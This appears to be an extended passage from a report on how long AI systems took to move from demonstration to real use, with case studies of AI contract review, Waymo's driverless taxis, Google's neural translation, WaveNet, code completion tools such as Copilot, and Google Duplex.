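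Lawyers' professional duties require a person to check the final work. Grossman and Cormack explain that in federal lawsuits, an attorney must certify after a reasonable inquiry that a response to a request for documents follows the court rules and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. The rules also treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond. These duties apply to the response as a whole, so sampling can help to satisfy them. Contract review has no equivalent standard, because one bad clause in a signed agreement can cost the client money. A general counsel quoted by LawSites said every lawyer must review their own work product, "with or without AI". Superlegal obtained a licence to sell legal services and still uses a specialist, whereas the maker of IDx-DR accepted liability so that clinics could do without one.

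Hourly billing, the explanation outsiders like best, can explain slow uptake only in law firms. A firm that charges by the hour loses income when a 92-minute task takes 26 seconds, and 60% of lawyers in the 2018 survey billed mainly that way. Above the Law's *Study Confirms AI Outperforms Experienced Attorneys At Reviewing Contracts* (2018) described the choice as simple for clients, who could refuse to pay for the hour. But LawGeex sold mostly to companies' own legal departments, which don't bill by the hour. Most of these departments didn't adopt such software, even though they needed no court's approval to use it on NDAs, as Prism Legal noted in 2018.

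For legal departments, the small saving may matter more. The lawyers in the LawGeex test took about 18 minutes per NDA. A company that signs 1,000 NDAs a year would save at most about 307 hours, or roughly two months of one lawyer's time. That is before counting the time spent reading the software's report, writing the playbook and negotiating changes. One participant, Grant Gulovsen, said in LawGeex's *20 Top Lawyers Beaten by Legal AI* that the test had shown him "how ridiculous it is" for attorneys to spend time on such similar documents.

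Longer contracts offer larger savings. Bechor says conventional lawyers charge $500 an hour, so 18 minutes costs about $150, not much more than Superlegal's $117. But a construction company that uses Superlegal told Artificial Lawyer it was probably spending a tenth of what it used to pay outside lawyers. Its contracts need redlining and judgement, tasks that people still did better in the 2025 tests.

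## Self-driving taxis

A lawyer can check a contract at any time before the client signs it, but a self-driving car needs a safety driver sitting in it, ready to take the wheel. Safety drivers cost about as much as taxi drivers, so self-driving taxis save money only without them. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, and by late 2026 it was selling more than half a million rides a week. Driving, the main example in "AI as Normal Technology", had a lag of four to 25 years before deployment, depending on the starting point.

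### Where to start counting

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering while they worked the accelerator and brake. The same year a German team's car drove from Munich to Denmark, mostly under its own control, with a person ready to take over.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then offered prizes for vehicles that could drive with nobody inside. In its March 2004 desert race, no vehicle got further than about seven miles. In October 2005, five finished a 132-mile course, and in November 2007, six finished a course through a mock town with other traffic. The courses were closed to public traffic.

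Google started its project in 2009, hired several people from the racing teams, and announced it in October 2010. Its cars had a person behind the wheel until October 2015, when Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas. Google made that ride public in December 2016, when it turned the project into Waymo. In December 2018 Waymo began charging for rides in the Phoenix suburbs, usually with an employee in the driver's seat. In October 2020 it opened the service there to everyone, with no employee in the car.

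| Starting point | To paid rides, mostly with a safety driver (December 2018) | To public rides without one (October 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive across the US, July 1995 | 23 years 5 months | 25 years 3 months |
| Desert race, October 2005 | 13 years 2 months | 15 years |
| Mock town race, November 2007 | 11 years 1 month | 12 years 11 months |
| Google's announcement, October 2010 | 8 years 2 months | 10 years |
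| Ride in Austin, October 2015 | 3 years 2 months | 5 years |

The Austin ride was the only demo in which a car carried a passenger on public roads with nobody able to take over. Unattended driving came into use five years after that ride, a shorter lag than the six years and four months between pix2code and ChatGPT's image input. The lag is three years and ten months if counted from December 2016, when outsiders heard about the ride.

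It took two decades to make the cars good enough to attempt a trip like the one in Austin even once. But many people had seen convincing demos earlier. Karpathy's perfect half-hour ride in 2013 or 2014 came six or seven years before the public service, and a passenger could not have told from that ride how often the car would have failed on others.

### Growth since 2020

The service stayed small for several years. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. According to FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, Waymo later announced 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. Weekly rides grew fivefold in eleven months and doubled in the next eleven. Waymo has announced no higher figure since, and its spokesperson still cited "over half a million trips each week" on 17 November 2026.

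California's regulator publishes a more exact count. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. The weekly rate was 50% higher than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous peak, in April. It had fallen to about 288,000 in July and August, when Waymo's cars were mostly off the freeways.

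Waymo has also spread to more cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026, the day Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. By the end of October, Waymo was in 15 cities and listed another 15 as "up next", according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to get around parts of San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, but they account for very little of the country's driving. FutureSearch puts Waymo's driverless mileage at about 6 million miles a week in late November. At that pace, Waymo would drive about 312 million miles a year, roughly one in every 10,000 of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022.

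### Forecasts by executives and by Rodney Brooks

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also tracks 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true. Waymo had by then been carrying the public without a driver for five years, so his count probably partly reflects a strict view of what counts as driverless.

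Brooks's own forecasts mostly took the form "no earlier than" a given year.

| Forecast of January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo was in 11 cities by April 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
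| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities in October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within at least part of a major US city | 2032 | Brooks says San Francisco has had something that looks like this since 2024 |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks was much closer than the executives, but the format of his forecasts helped him. A forecast of "no earlier than 2028" can fail only if the event happens before 2028. The forecast that mattered most failed this way by about eight years. It concerned taxis that stop wherever the passenger asks, which is what makes a taxi useful. The first forecast also missed by about three months, if the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city.

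In a mid-2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks agreed to count services like Waymo's towards the 50 cities in his forecast. But he said the forecast was still safe because he could not see Waymo growing fast enough in 2027. That looks right, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in a year.

Waymo's own forecasts were unreliable even after it had a working product. Waymo (2025) said it was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, about twice the figure it was giving in November. In February 2026, when it operated in six metropolitan areas, it planned to expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year. By the end of October it had added about nine.

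### Who is driving when a car asks for help

Brooks still objects that Waymo's cars rely on human help when they get stuck, so they are not driverless in the sense that companies promised in 2017. He describes customer agents who answer riders, remote staff who give the car instructions such as to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who are paid around $20 a job for tasks like closing a door that a passenger left open.

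Brooks wrote in January 2026 that companies do not publish how often their cars need remote help, and that people believe it is every few miles. The Californian rate is much lower. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, which is about 4 per 100 rides and 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or roughly one every 200 miles. The regulator's figure counts stops, so it may leave out help given to moving cars, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

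Waymo's rides still count as unattended use because the remote worker only answers questions, while the car does the steering and braking. There may be no questions on 96% of rides. By the same standard, the eye-screening program IDx-DR works unattended even though it sends unusable photographs to a specialist.

Waymo's rate of remote help per mile was the same in the second and third quarters, so for now the help it needs grows in proportion to the miles it drives. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether self-driving taxis ever make a profit.

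### How many miles it takes to prove a car is safe

People usually explain the delay by saying that safety is hard to prove, and for deaths the arithmetic is discouraging. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Suppose that a company's cars have fatal crashes at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then

P = e^(−rn)

A clean record rules out a given fatal crash rate with 95% confidence if it had at most a 5% chance of happening at that rate. At r fatal crashes per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, the highest plausible rate is therefore about 3/n. Lowering that to 1.09 per 100 million miles takes about 275 million miles, a figure that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2016.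 A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. One fatal crash along the way raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million, even if other drivers caused the crashes.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers much sooner. The table uses the crash rates Waymo publishes for its own cars and for human drivers in the same areas. The last column applies the 3/n rule to each human rate.

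| Outcome | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Miles without a crash needed to match humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 0.8 million |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 (national, deaths) | Included in the row above | 275 million |

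Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. At about 3.9 million miles a week, they must have passed 275 million in the first half of July, five years and nine months after the public service opened. They drove another 33.3 million miles in California alone over the next three months, which brought the total above 300 million by October.

Waymo therefore removed the driver before it had statistical proof about deaths. It relied on what it calls a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. It then checked that argument against the record on the road. IDx-DR's makers could get their proof before release, in a six-month trial, because about a quarter of the patients had the disease the product detects.

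In published results covering 271.3 million miles, Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Injury crashes of any severity were 82% less common, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and the count includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

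There are reasons to think that the comparison flatters the cars, though not by enough to reverse it:

- Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human rates for airbags and serious injuries have no such adjustment.
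- The human drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.
- The human figures leave out freeways and come from cities with little or no snow. They are no guide to how the cars compare on a freeway at 65 miles an hour, or in a Denver winter.

Quartz (2026) also objects that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This fairly limits the claim that computers generally drive better than people, but it matters less for a taxi service, which has to be safe only where it operates. Waymo compiled the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal law requires it to file, released the data, and had the method peer-reviewed.

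California's figures, which count even the slightest contact, are consistent with this. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% farther.

### Rare situations

A car that is safer than a person on an average mile can still do something no person would do. Brooks described a case from November 2025, when a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of his truck on a steep San Francisco street outside Brooks's house. An empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked at it until it backed off, but it tried twice more before turning around, which he attributed to a remote worker stepping in. He thought any human driver would have understood the situation.

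Events that are unlikely on any one trip happen constantly across a large fleet, and all of its cars run the same software. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes request confirmation from a person first, a precaution Waymo introduced when its fleet was small. So many requests came in at once that the remote staff fell behind, and cars sat blocking intersections until Waymo suspended the service.

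The cars' handling of freeway construction has proved harder to fix. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* traces the problem to 18 May 2026, when Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones. The company took its cars off freeways, recalled nearly 4,000 for a software correction, and put them back at the end of July. In November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get round a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic.

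California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the company's reply that nobody was hurt near a construction site and no vehicles collided. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

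The freeway ban shows that a product can lose a milestone after reaching it. In late 2026 Waymo's cars still drive unattended on city streets, as they have for six years, but no longer on freeways. One correction may also not be enough. The November incidents involved the same kind of error as the May ones, even though the company had already made a fix and the state had imposed conditions. Karpathy's rule that each further nine of reliability takes as much work as the last would predict such repeated errors.

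One rare event ended the business of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, which belonged to General Motors. Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco, where it began charging for rides in June 2022. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her underneath it.

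Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems, and its handling of the crash probably hurt the company as much as the crash itself. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and shut Cruise down in December 2024. Cruise also admitted that people had been intervening a few percent of the time. In a table of lags, Cruise's service counts as released in 2022 and withdrawn in 2023.

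### Maps, cars and empty miles

OpenAI could give image input to all of ChatGPT's paying users within two weeks, but Waymo has to open one area at a time because its cars compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map that the company makes beforehand. Employees first drive the new streets, and the company then tests its cars on closed courses and public roads. Throughout 2025, Brooks saw Waymos with people at the wheel between San Francisco and San Jose. The company didn't announce driverless operation across the whole 260-square-mile corridor until November.

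Extending an existing service is quicker. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that Waymo planned to complete within a week. Regulatory approval adds a step in some states. In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's plan to serve an area covering 18 counties, up from five in the company's earlier reports. Waymo said it would move into them gradually.

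Tesla has tried to avoid most of this work. It sells ordinary cars with camera-based driving software that owners supervise from the driver's seat. Waymo also uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone "aren't enough". If Tesla is right, it could turn on a taxi service across millions of cars that its customers have already bought. Musk assumed this in 2019 when he promised over a million such taxis within a year.

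Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. The company reported at least seven accidents by October. That month Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double, which would make about 60. He had also named six more cities for 2025, and by Brooks's account none of them opened on time. In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a person in it or in a car following behind. Tesla's service area in Houston had grown to roughly 250 square miles by October 2026, but a bigger area doesn't show that the cars can drive unsupervised. Brooks is a severe critic of Musk, but by his dates Tesla is years behind Waymo, whose approach looked slower and more expensive.

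Waymo's approach is expensive because it has to provide the cars, sensors, depots and staff, while Uber's drivers bring their own cars, clean them and close the doors. Waymo had 1,500 cars in May 2025, and recall filings from November 2026 cover 4,488. If all of those were in service, half a million rides a week would be about 16 rides per car per day.

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second, so the cars drove about 1.9 miles for each paid mile. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing new territory, and that the partial return to freeways may have left the cars badly spread out. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between fares. Waymo pays no driver on those miles, but it still pays for remote help, and that cost rises with distance rather than with the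 number of rides.

Investors have so far been willing to cover Waymo's losses. The company raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Its owner, Alphabet, does not report Waymo's results separately. Hong reports that the division containing Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, or about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. The division includes other businesses, so not all of the loss comes from self-driving, but Waymo has not yet shown that removing the driver is profitable, six years after it did so.

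## Translation, synthetic speech and code completion: the fast cases

Waymo took five years to get from one passenger's ride in Austin to a driverless service for the public. During those years, other teams at Google turned two research systems into products used by far more people, each in about a year. A neural network took over Chinese-to-English translation in Google Translate in September 2016, and another supplied the voice of the Google Assistant from October 2017. Code completion, in which software suggests the next piece of a program while a programmer types, went from research to product almost as fast.

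### Google Translate

Google Translate launched in 2006 with phrase-based translation, which splits a sentence into words and short phrases and translates them largely separately. In 2014 researchers published a method in which one neural network reads the whole sentence and another writes the translation. It matched phrase-based systems on modest-sized public tests, according to *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016). It did poorly on long sentences because the first network had to compress the whole sentence into one fixed set of numbers. Attention, also published in 2014, removed that limit by giving the second network access to every part of the source sentence. The method was still too slow for a live service and poor at rare words.

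Google began work on its own neural translation system in September 2015 and expected to need three years. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, says it took 13.5 months, which fits the launch of eight languages in November 2016. Chinese to English had gone live two months earlier, and by August 2017 the neural system covered 97 languages. Unlike the car executives of the same period, who promised too much too soon, Google's translation team overestimated the time it needed, by a factor of almost three.

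Much of the work went into speed. By Schuster's account, the team cut the time per sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 in two months. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe how. A network spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers called weights, and the team stored each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127:

stored weight = round(127 × weight ÷ largest weight in the same row, ignoring signs)

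Computers multiply small whole numbers much faster than long decimals, so the team rounded the network's numbers. Rounding errors can build up over a sentence, so the team kept the network's running totals within fixed limits during training. On TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, the rounded network translated 6,003 test sentences in 384 seconds. The unrounded one took 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors and 3,028 on a graphics chip, and the two versions scored almost identically on an automatic quality measure. To handle rare words, the team cut text into fragments, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". A vocabulary of about 32,000 fragments could spell out any word.

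Google announced that the new system had reduced translation errors by 55% to 85% on major language pairs, a figure based on quality ratings rather than error counts. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences per pair, drawn at random from Wikipedia and news sites, on a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The reported reduction is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. The last column below measures the same gains against a perfect score instead.

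| Language pair | Old system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of gap to humans closed | Share of gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% | 49% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% | 31% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% | 34% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% | 28% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% | 25% |
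| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% | 28% |

Human translators are a fairer comparison, because even their work scored only about 5, which suggests that the raters were strict or the sentences ambiguous. But the sentences were short, simple and out of context, and the ratings were noisy. In one public test, the old system's ungrammatical French translation of a sentence about a dog walker got a 6, a score the researchers disputed. The neural system's translation, which turned the dog walker into a dog sled, got a 2.

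Google launched neural translation for Chinese to English, which had the lowest neural score of the six language pairs but the largest gain over the old system, 0.57 points. The launch decision depended on the gain, and more than 0.1 was enough, according to Schuster's slides. From the first day, the neural system handled every Chinese-to-English translation in Google's web and mobile apps, about 18 million a day.

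The system still made mistakes that a human translator would not. Le and Schuster mention dropped words and mistranslated names. Fifteen months after launch, Schuster was still showing examples in which "5 days ago" became "6 days ago" in Korean and the input "xxx" produced the Chinese for "Oxford dictionary".

### WaveNet

Older speech software mostly joined up short recordings of an actor's voice. In *WaveNet*, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained a network to produce the sound wave itself. Digital audio is a list of numbers, at least 16,000 for each second, and WaveNet predicted each one from those before it. Listeners rated its American English 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for a recorded human. WaveNet therefore closed about half the gap between the older system and the human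 recording, calculated in the same way as Google's translation figures.

WaveNet was far too slow for conversation. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports that it generated 172 audio samples a second on a graphics chip. Google wanted 24,000 samples a second for its product, so one second of speech would have taken about 140 seconds to produce. Researchers had already made a version that ran in real time, but only by shrinking the network, which made it sound much worse.

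The delay came from the order of work, since WaveNet could not start on one number until it had finished the one before. But the network needed that order only to produce audio. Given a finished clip, it could calculate how probable every number in it was, all at the same time. The DeepMind team used this to train a second network, the "student", in four steps:

1. The student turns random noise into a whole clip at once.
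2. The original WaveNet, the "teacher", calculates the probability of each number in the clip.
3. The training program adjusts the student so that its clips become more probable by the teacher's reckoning.
4. The process repeats, a million times in all.

The quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(student, teacher) = H(student, teacher) − H(student)

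The first term is large when the student produces sounds to which the teacher assigns low probability. The second, the entropy, measures how varied the student's output is. Without it, the student would learn to produce only the teacher's most probable sound, which does not resemble speech. Even with both terms, the student's output tended to sound whispered, so the team added a penalty for clips whose loudness at different pitches did not match that of real speech.

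The student network produced more than 500,000 audio samples a second, and listeners rated its speech as highly as its teacher's. On 4 October 2017, about 13 months after the first paper, Google put it into the Assistant in American English and Japanese, where it took 50 milliseconds to produce a second of speech (van den Oord and Walters, 2017, *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*). Besides the work of speeding up the network, fitting it into the Assistant took "an equally significant engineering effort" (van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin, 2017, *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet*).

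Users heard a smaller improvement than the paper had reported. By the launch, the best older method had risen to 4.19 for the main American voice, probably helped by more recordings. The new voice scored 4.35 and a human scored 4.67, so it closed a third of the gap between the older method and a human, which was enough to justify replacing the old voice.

### Code completion

Programmers had used code completion for decades before neural networks improved it. Microsoft's IntelliSense, released in 1996, looked up which commands could legally come next and listed them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, describes this method as having a hard limit, because a lookup table cannot write anything new.

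The first neural code-completion tools reached users with hardly any delay. In July 2019 Jacob Jackson, a student at the University of Waterloo, released Deep TabNine, an add-on for existing code editors. It was based on OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *This AI powered autocompleter tool can speed up your coding*. The model needed too much computing power to respond quickly on a laptop, so Jackson also offered it from rented servers (Wan 2019, *Deep TabNine*). Microsoft's neural system for suggesting commands was already running in the company's Visual Studio Code editor when *Pythia* (Svyatkovskiy, Zhao and colleagues 2019) described it. Its successor, which could finish whole lines, was also already deployed when *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Fu and colleagues 2020) presented it in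 May 2020.

Writing a whole function took longer. In 2020 OpenAI found that GPT-3, its general language model, could write simple programs from a written description, although nobody had trained it to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a model trained on 159 gigabytes of Python code and given 164 new programming problems, each with tests to check the answer. Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt. GPT-3 solved none, and the largest free Tabnine model solved 2.6%.

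With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one answer that passed the tests on 70.2% of problems. That would work well in a demo, but an editor has no tests for a function the programmer is still writing, so it has to offer one suggestion and leave the programmer to judge it. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of problems when tests were used to choose the best of 100 answers, and 44.5% when the answer with the highest probability under the model was used instead.

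GitHub, which Microsoft owns, built Copilot on a version of Codex and opened a limited preview on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021), days before the Codex paper came out. Chief executive Nat Friedman said the company had worked on it with OpenAI for a year and that hundreds of its developers already used it daily (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). GitHub made Copilot generally available on 21 June 2022 at $10 a month, after 1.2 million developers had tried the preview (GitHub, 2022).

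### How often programmers said no

Developers rejected about three in four of Copilot's suggestions. The most detailed early figures come from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, who worked at GitHub, matched survey answers from 2,047 preview users with four weeks of records from their editors.

| Average per user over four weeks | Number |
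|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been useful | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Accepted and mostly unchanged after ten minutes | 382 |
| Accepted and completely unchanged after ten minutes | 241 |

Of the suggestions Copilot showed, programmers accepted 27%, and only 13% were still in the code unedited ten minutes later. Copilot showed no suggestion six times out of seven (first row of the table), partly because it dropped a request if the programmer kept typing before the answer arrived.

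Other companies measured similar rates. Ziegler and colleagues note a rate of 10% for Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, while *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) cites about 22% for a tool inside Meta and 25% to 34% for one inside Google. One IntelliCode system had the right command among its top five suggestions 90% of the time in offline tests, but 70% in live use.

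Users did not seem to mind the rejections, though ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* took them as a bad sign. In the GitHub survey, how productive people felt was more closely tied to their acceptance rate than to how much of the accepted code survived, perhaps because a rough draft is useful even to someone who rewrites it. The correlation with acceptance rate was only 0.24, though, which accounts for about 6% of the differences between users. People can also feel productive without working faster. Ziegler and colleagues cite a small experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster than with IntelliCode.

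GitHub's headline figure for Copilot was the share of code it wrote. At general release, this was "nearly 40%" in files where Copilot was switched on, for popular languages such as Python. GitHub later reported 27% for June 2022 and 46% for a later date, across all languages. These percentages measure how much of the code Copilot wrote, so they cannot be compared with acceptance rates or used to judge the code's quality.

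### The lags

| System | Starting point | Release | Lag | Who checked each result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's neural translation | Neural methods match older systems on public tests, 2014 | September 2016 | About 2 years | Nobody |
| WaveNet | First paper, September 2016 | October 2017 | About 13 months | Nobody |
| Microsoft's neural command suggestions | Pythia paper, November 2019 | Before the paper | Negative | The programmer |
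| GitHub Copilot | GPT-3 writes simple programs, 2020 | June 2022 | About 2 years, or 1 to the preview | The programmer |

These lags measure how long a new method took to reach a product. The lag for translation would be far longer if it were measured for the task itself. Google Translate had been available for ten years when the neural system arrived, and the old version had already provided the app, the data and the users. Google had spent those years improving the old method, and Schuster wrote that some of the neural gains were as big as all the gains from that decade combined.

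### Replacing an engine

All of these systems went into products that people already used. Google's users got neural translation without doing anything, and programmers could quickly add Copilot to their editors as a plug-in. A clinic that wanted IDx-DR, by contrast, had to buy a camera and train staff to use it. Google's existing products also set an easy standard, since a new translation or voice only had to beat the previous one. Waymo had no earlier driverless taxi to improve on, so the public compared it with human drivers.

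Owning the networks, the chips and the products helped Google, because the people who wanted the speed-up could order it from colleagues. But one company does not have to own everything. In code completion, OpenAI trained Codex and GitHub sold Copilot, though Microsoft owned GitHub and was OpenAI's partner, which made the arrangement closer than most. As a student, Jackson built Deep TabNine on another organisation's model.

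No regulator had to approve these releases, so Google could launch one language pair as soon as it was ready and add others as they improved. Errors also usually did little harm. An oddly stressed word in a weather forecast is harmless, and a programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion by continuing to type. How much harm an error does, compared with the benefit of a correct answer, probably matters more than any other condition here, since it also explains why nobody demanded prior approval.

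Some errors were hard to see. A programmer can read a code suggestion before accepting it but may miss a subtle bug. A Google Translate user who cannot read Korean has no way to notice that "five days" has become "six days". Neural translation makes errors harder to notice because its sentences read smoothly even when they are wrong. Translation still went live quickly because most readers wanted the gist of a page, and a wrong detail seldom mattered to them.

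A product that was easy to release could still fail as a business. Kite, which made a completion tool for Python, had about 30,000 users when it raised $17 million in January 2019 and about 500,000 on its free tier when it closed in November 2022, according to *Vibe Coding*. It closed five months after Copilot went on general sale.

### What "live" covered

The short lags apply to uses that tolerate mistakes. Copilot's release counts only as use with human checking, since no suggestion enters a program until the programmer accepts it. Use without that check is a separate milestone, which applies to the coding agents that came later.

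People used Google's translations without review from the first day, but for casual reading. Professional translation, where a client pays for a contract or manual with every name and number right, changed more slowly. The 2016 system translated each sentence in isolation, so it could not keep terms consistent across a document. It also tended to drop words, so someone had to compare every sentence with the original. In December 2017 Schuster still listed full-document translation as an open research problem. By then, the lag from the 2014 methods was more than three years for professional translation, although the same methods had been translating web pages for fifteen months.

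## Google Duplex and early web agents

Google Duplex, announced on 8 May 2018, acted for the user, whereas a translation or a code suggestion leaves the user to act on it. Duplex phoned a business, talked to whoever answered and made a booking. Around the same time, researchers were trying to teach software to use web pages as people do, with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Of the systems shown between 2015 and 2020, Duplex and these web agents most resemble today's AI agents. Duplex had its first public users after about six months, though people in a call centre made many of the calls. The web agents never became a product, and general software of that kind took about eight years to reach the public.

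### The recorded calls

At Google's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. The voice paused and said "um", and the people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a computer. Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, described what the system does each time the other person speaks:

1. A speech recognition program turns the words into text.
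2. A neural network combines the text with features of the sound, the conversation so far and the details of the booking, and works out a reply.
3. A speech program reads the reply aloud, using joined-up recordings for some of it and WaveNet, the synthetic voice Google already used in its Assistant, for the rest.

Phone conversations are difficult to automate because the line is noisy, people correct themselves mid-sentence, and "OK for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people. Google simplified the problem mainly by limiting Duplex to a few kinds of call, such as booking a table or asking about holiday opening hours, and it could not hold a general conversation. The engineers trained the network on anonymised phone conversations, with a separate understanding model for each kind of call.

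People expect an instant answer to "hello?", so Duplex skipped its main network in such cases and used a faster, rougher method that could respond in under a tenth of a second. After a complicated sentence, a short delay sounded more natural. Duplex's "ums" also filled the time it needed to work out a reply.

When Duplex recognised that it could not finish a call, for example because the appointment was unusually complex, it signalled a human operator to take over. Operators also trained it on each new kind of call, listening in and correcting it until it performed well enough to work alone. Leviathan and Matias reported that it completed "the majority of its tasks" without an operator.

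### Were the calls real?

Nine days after the announcement, Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) questioned the recordings. Its reporters had phoned more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and all of them gave their names when they answered. Neither business in the recordings gave its name or asked for the customer's phone number, and there was no obvious background noise. Google would not say whether it had edited the calls, and it refused to name the businesses even after Axios offered a written promise not to identify them publicly.

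Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* cited a person familiar with the matter who said Google had edited some recordings to protect the businesses' identity. Such edits would explain the missing names but not the missing questions. Mashable traced one restaurant from a photograph of two Duplex engineers eating a meal the software had booked. The restaurant's manager said Google had given no advance notice of the test, according to SiliconANGLE (2018), so at least one of Google's published examples seems to have involved a real restaurant that had not been warned.

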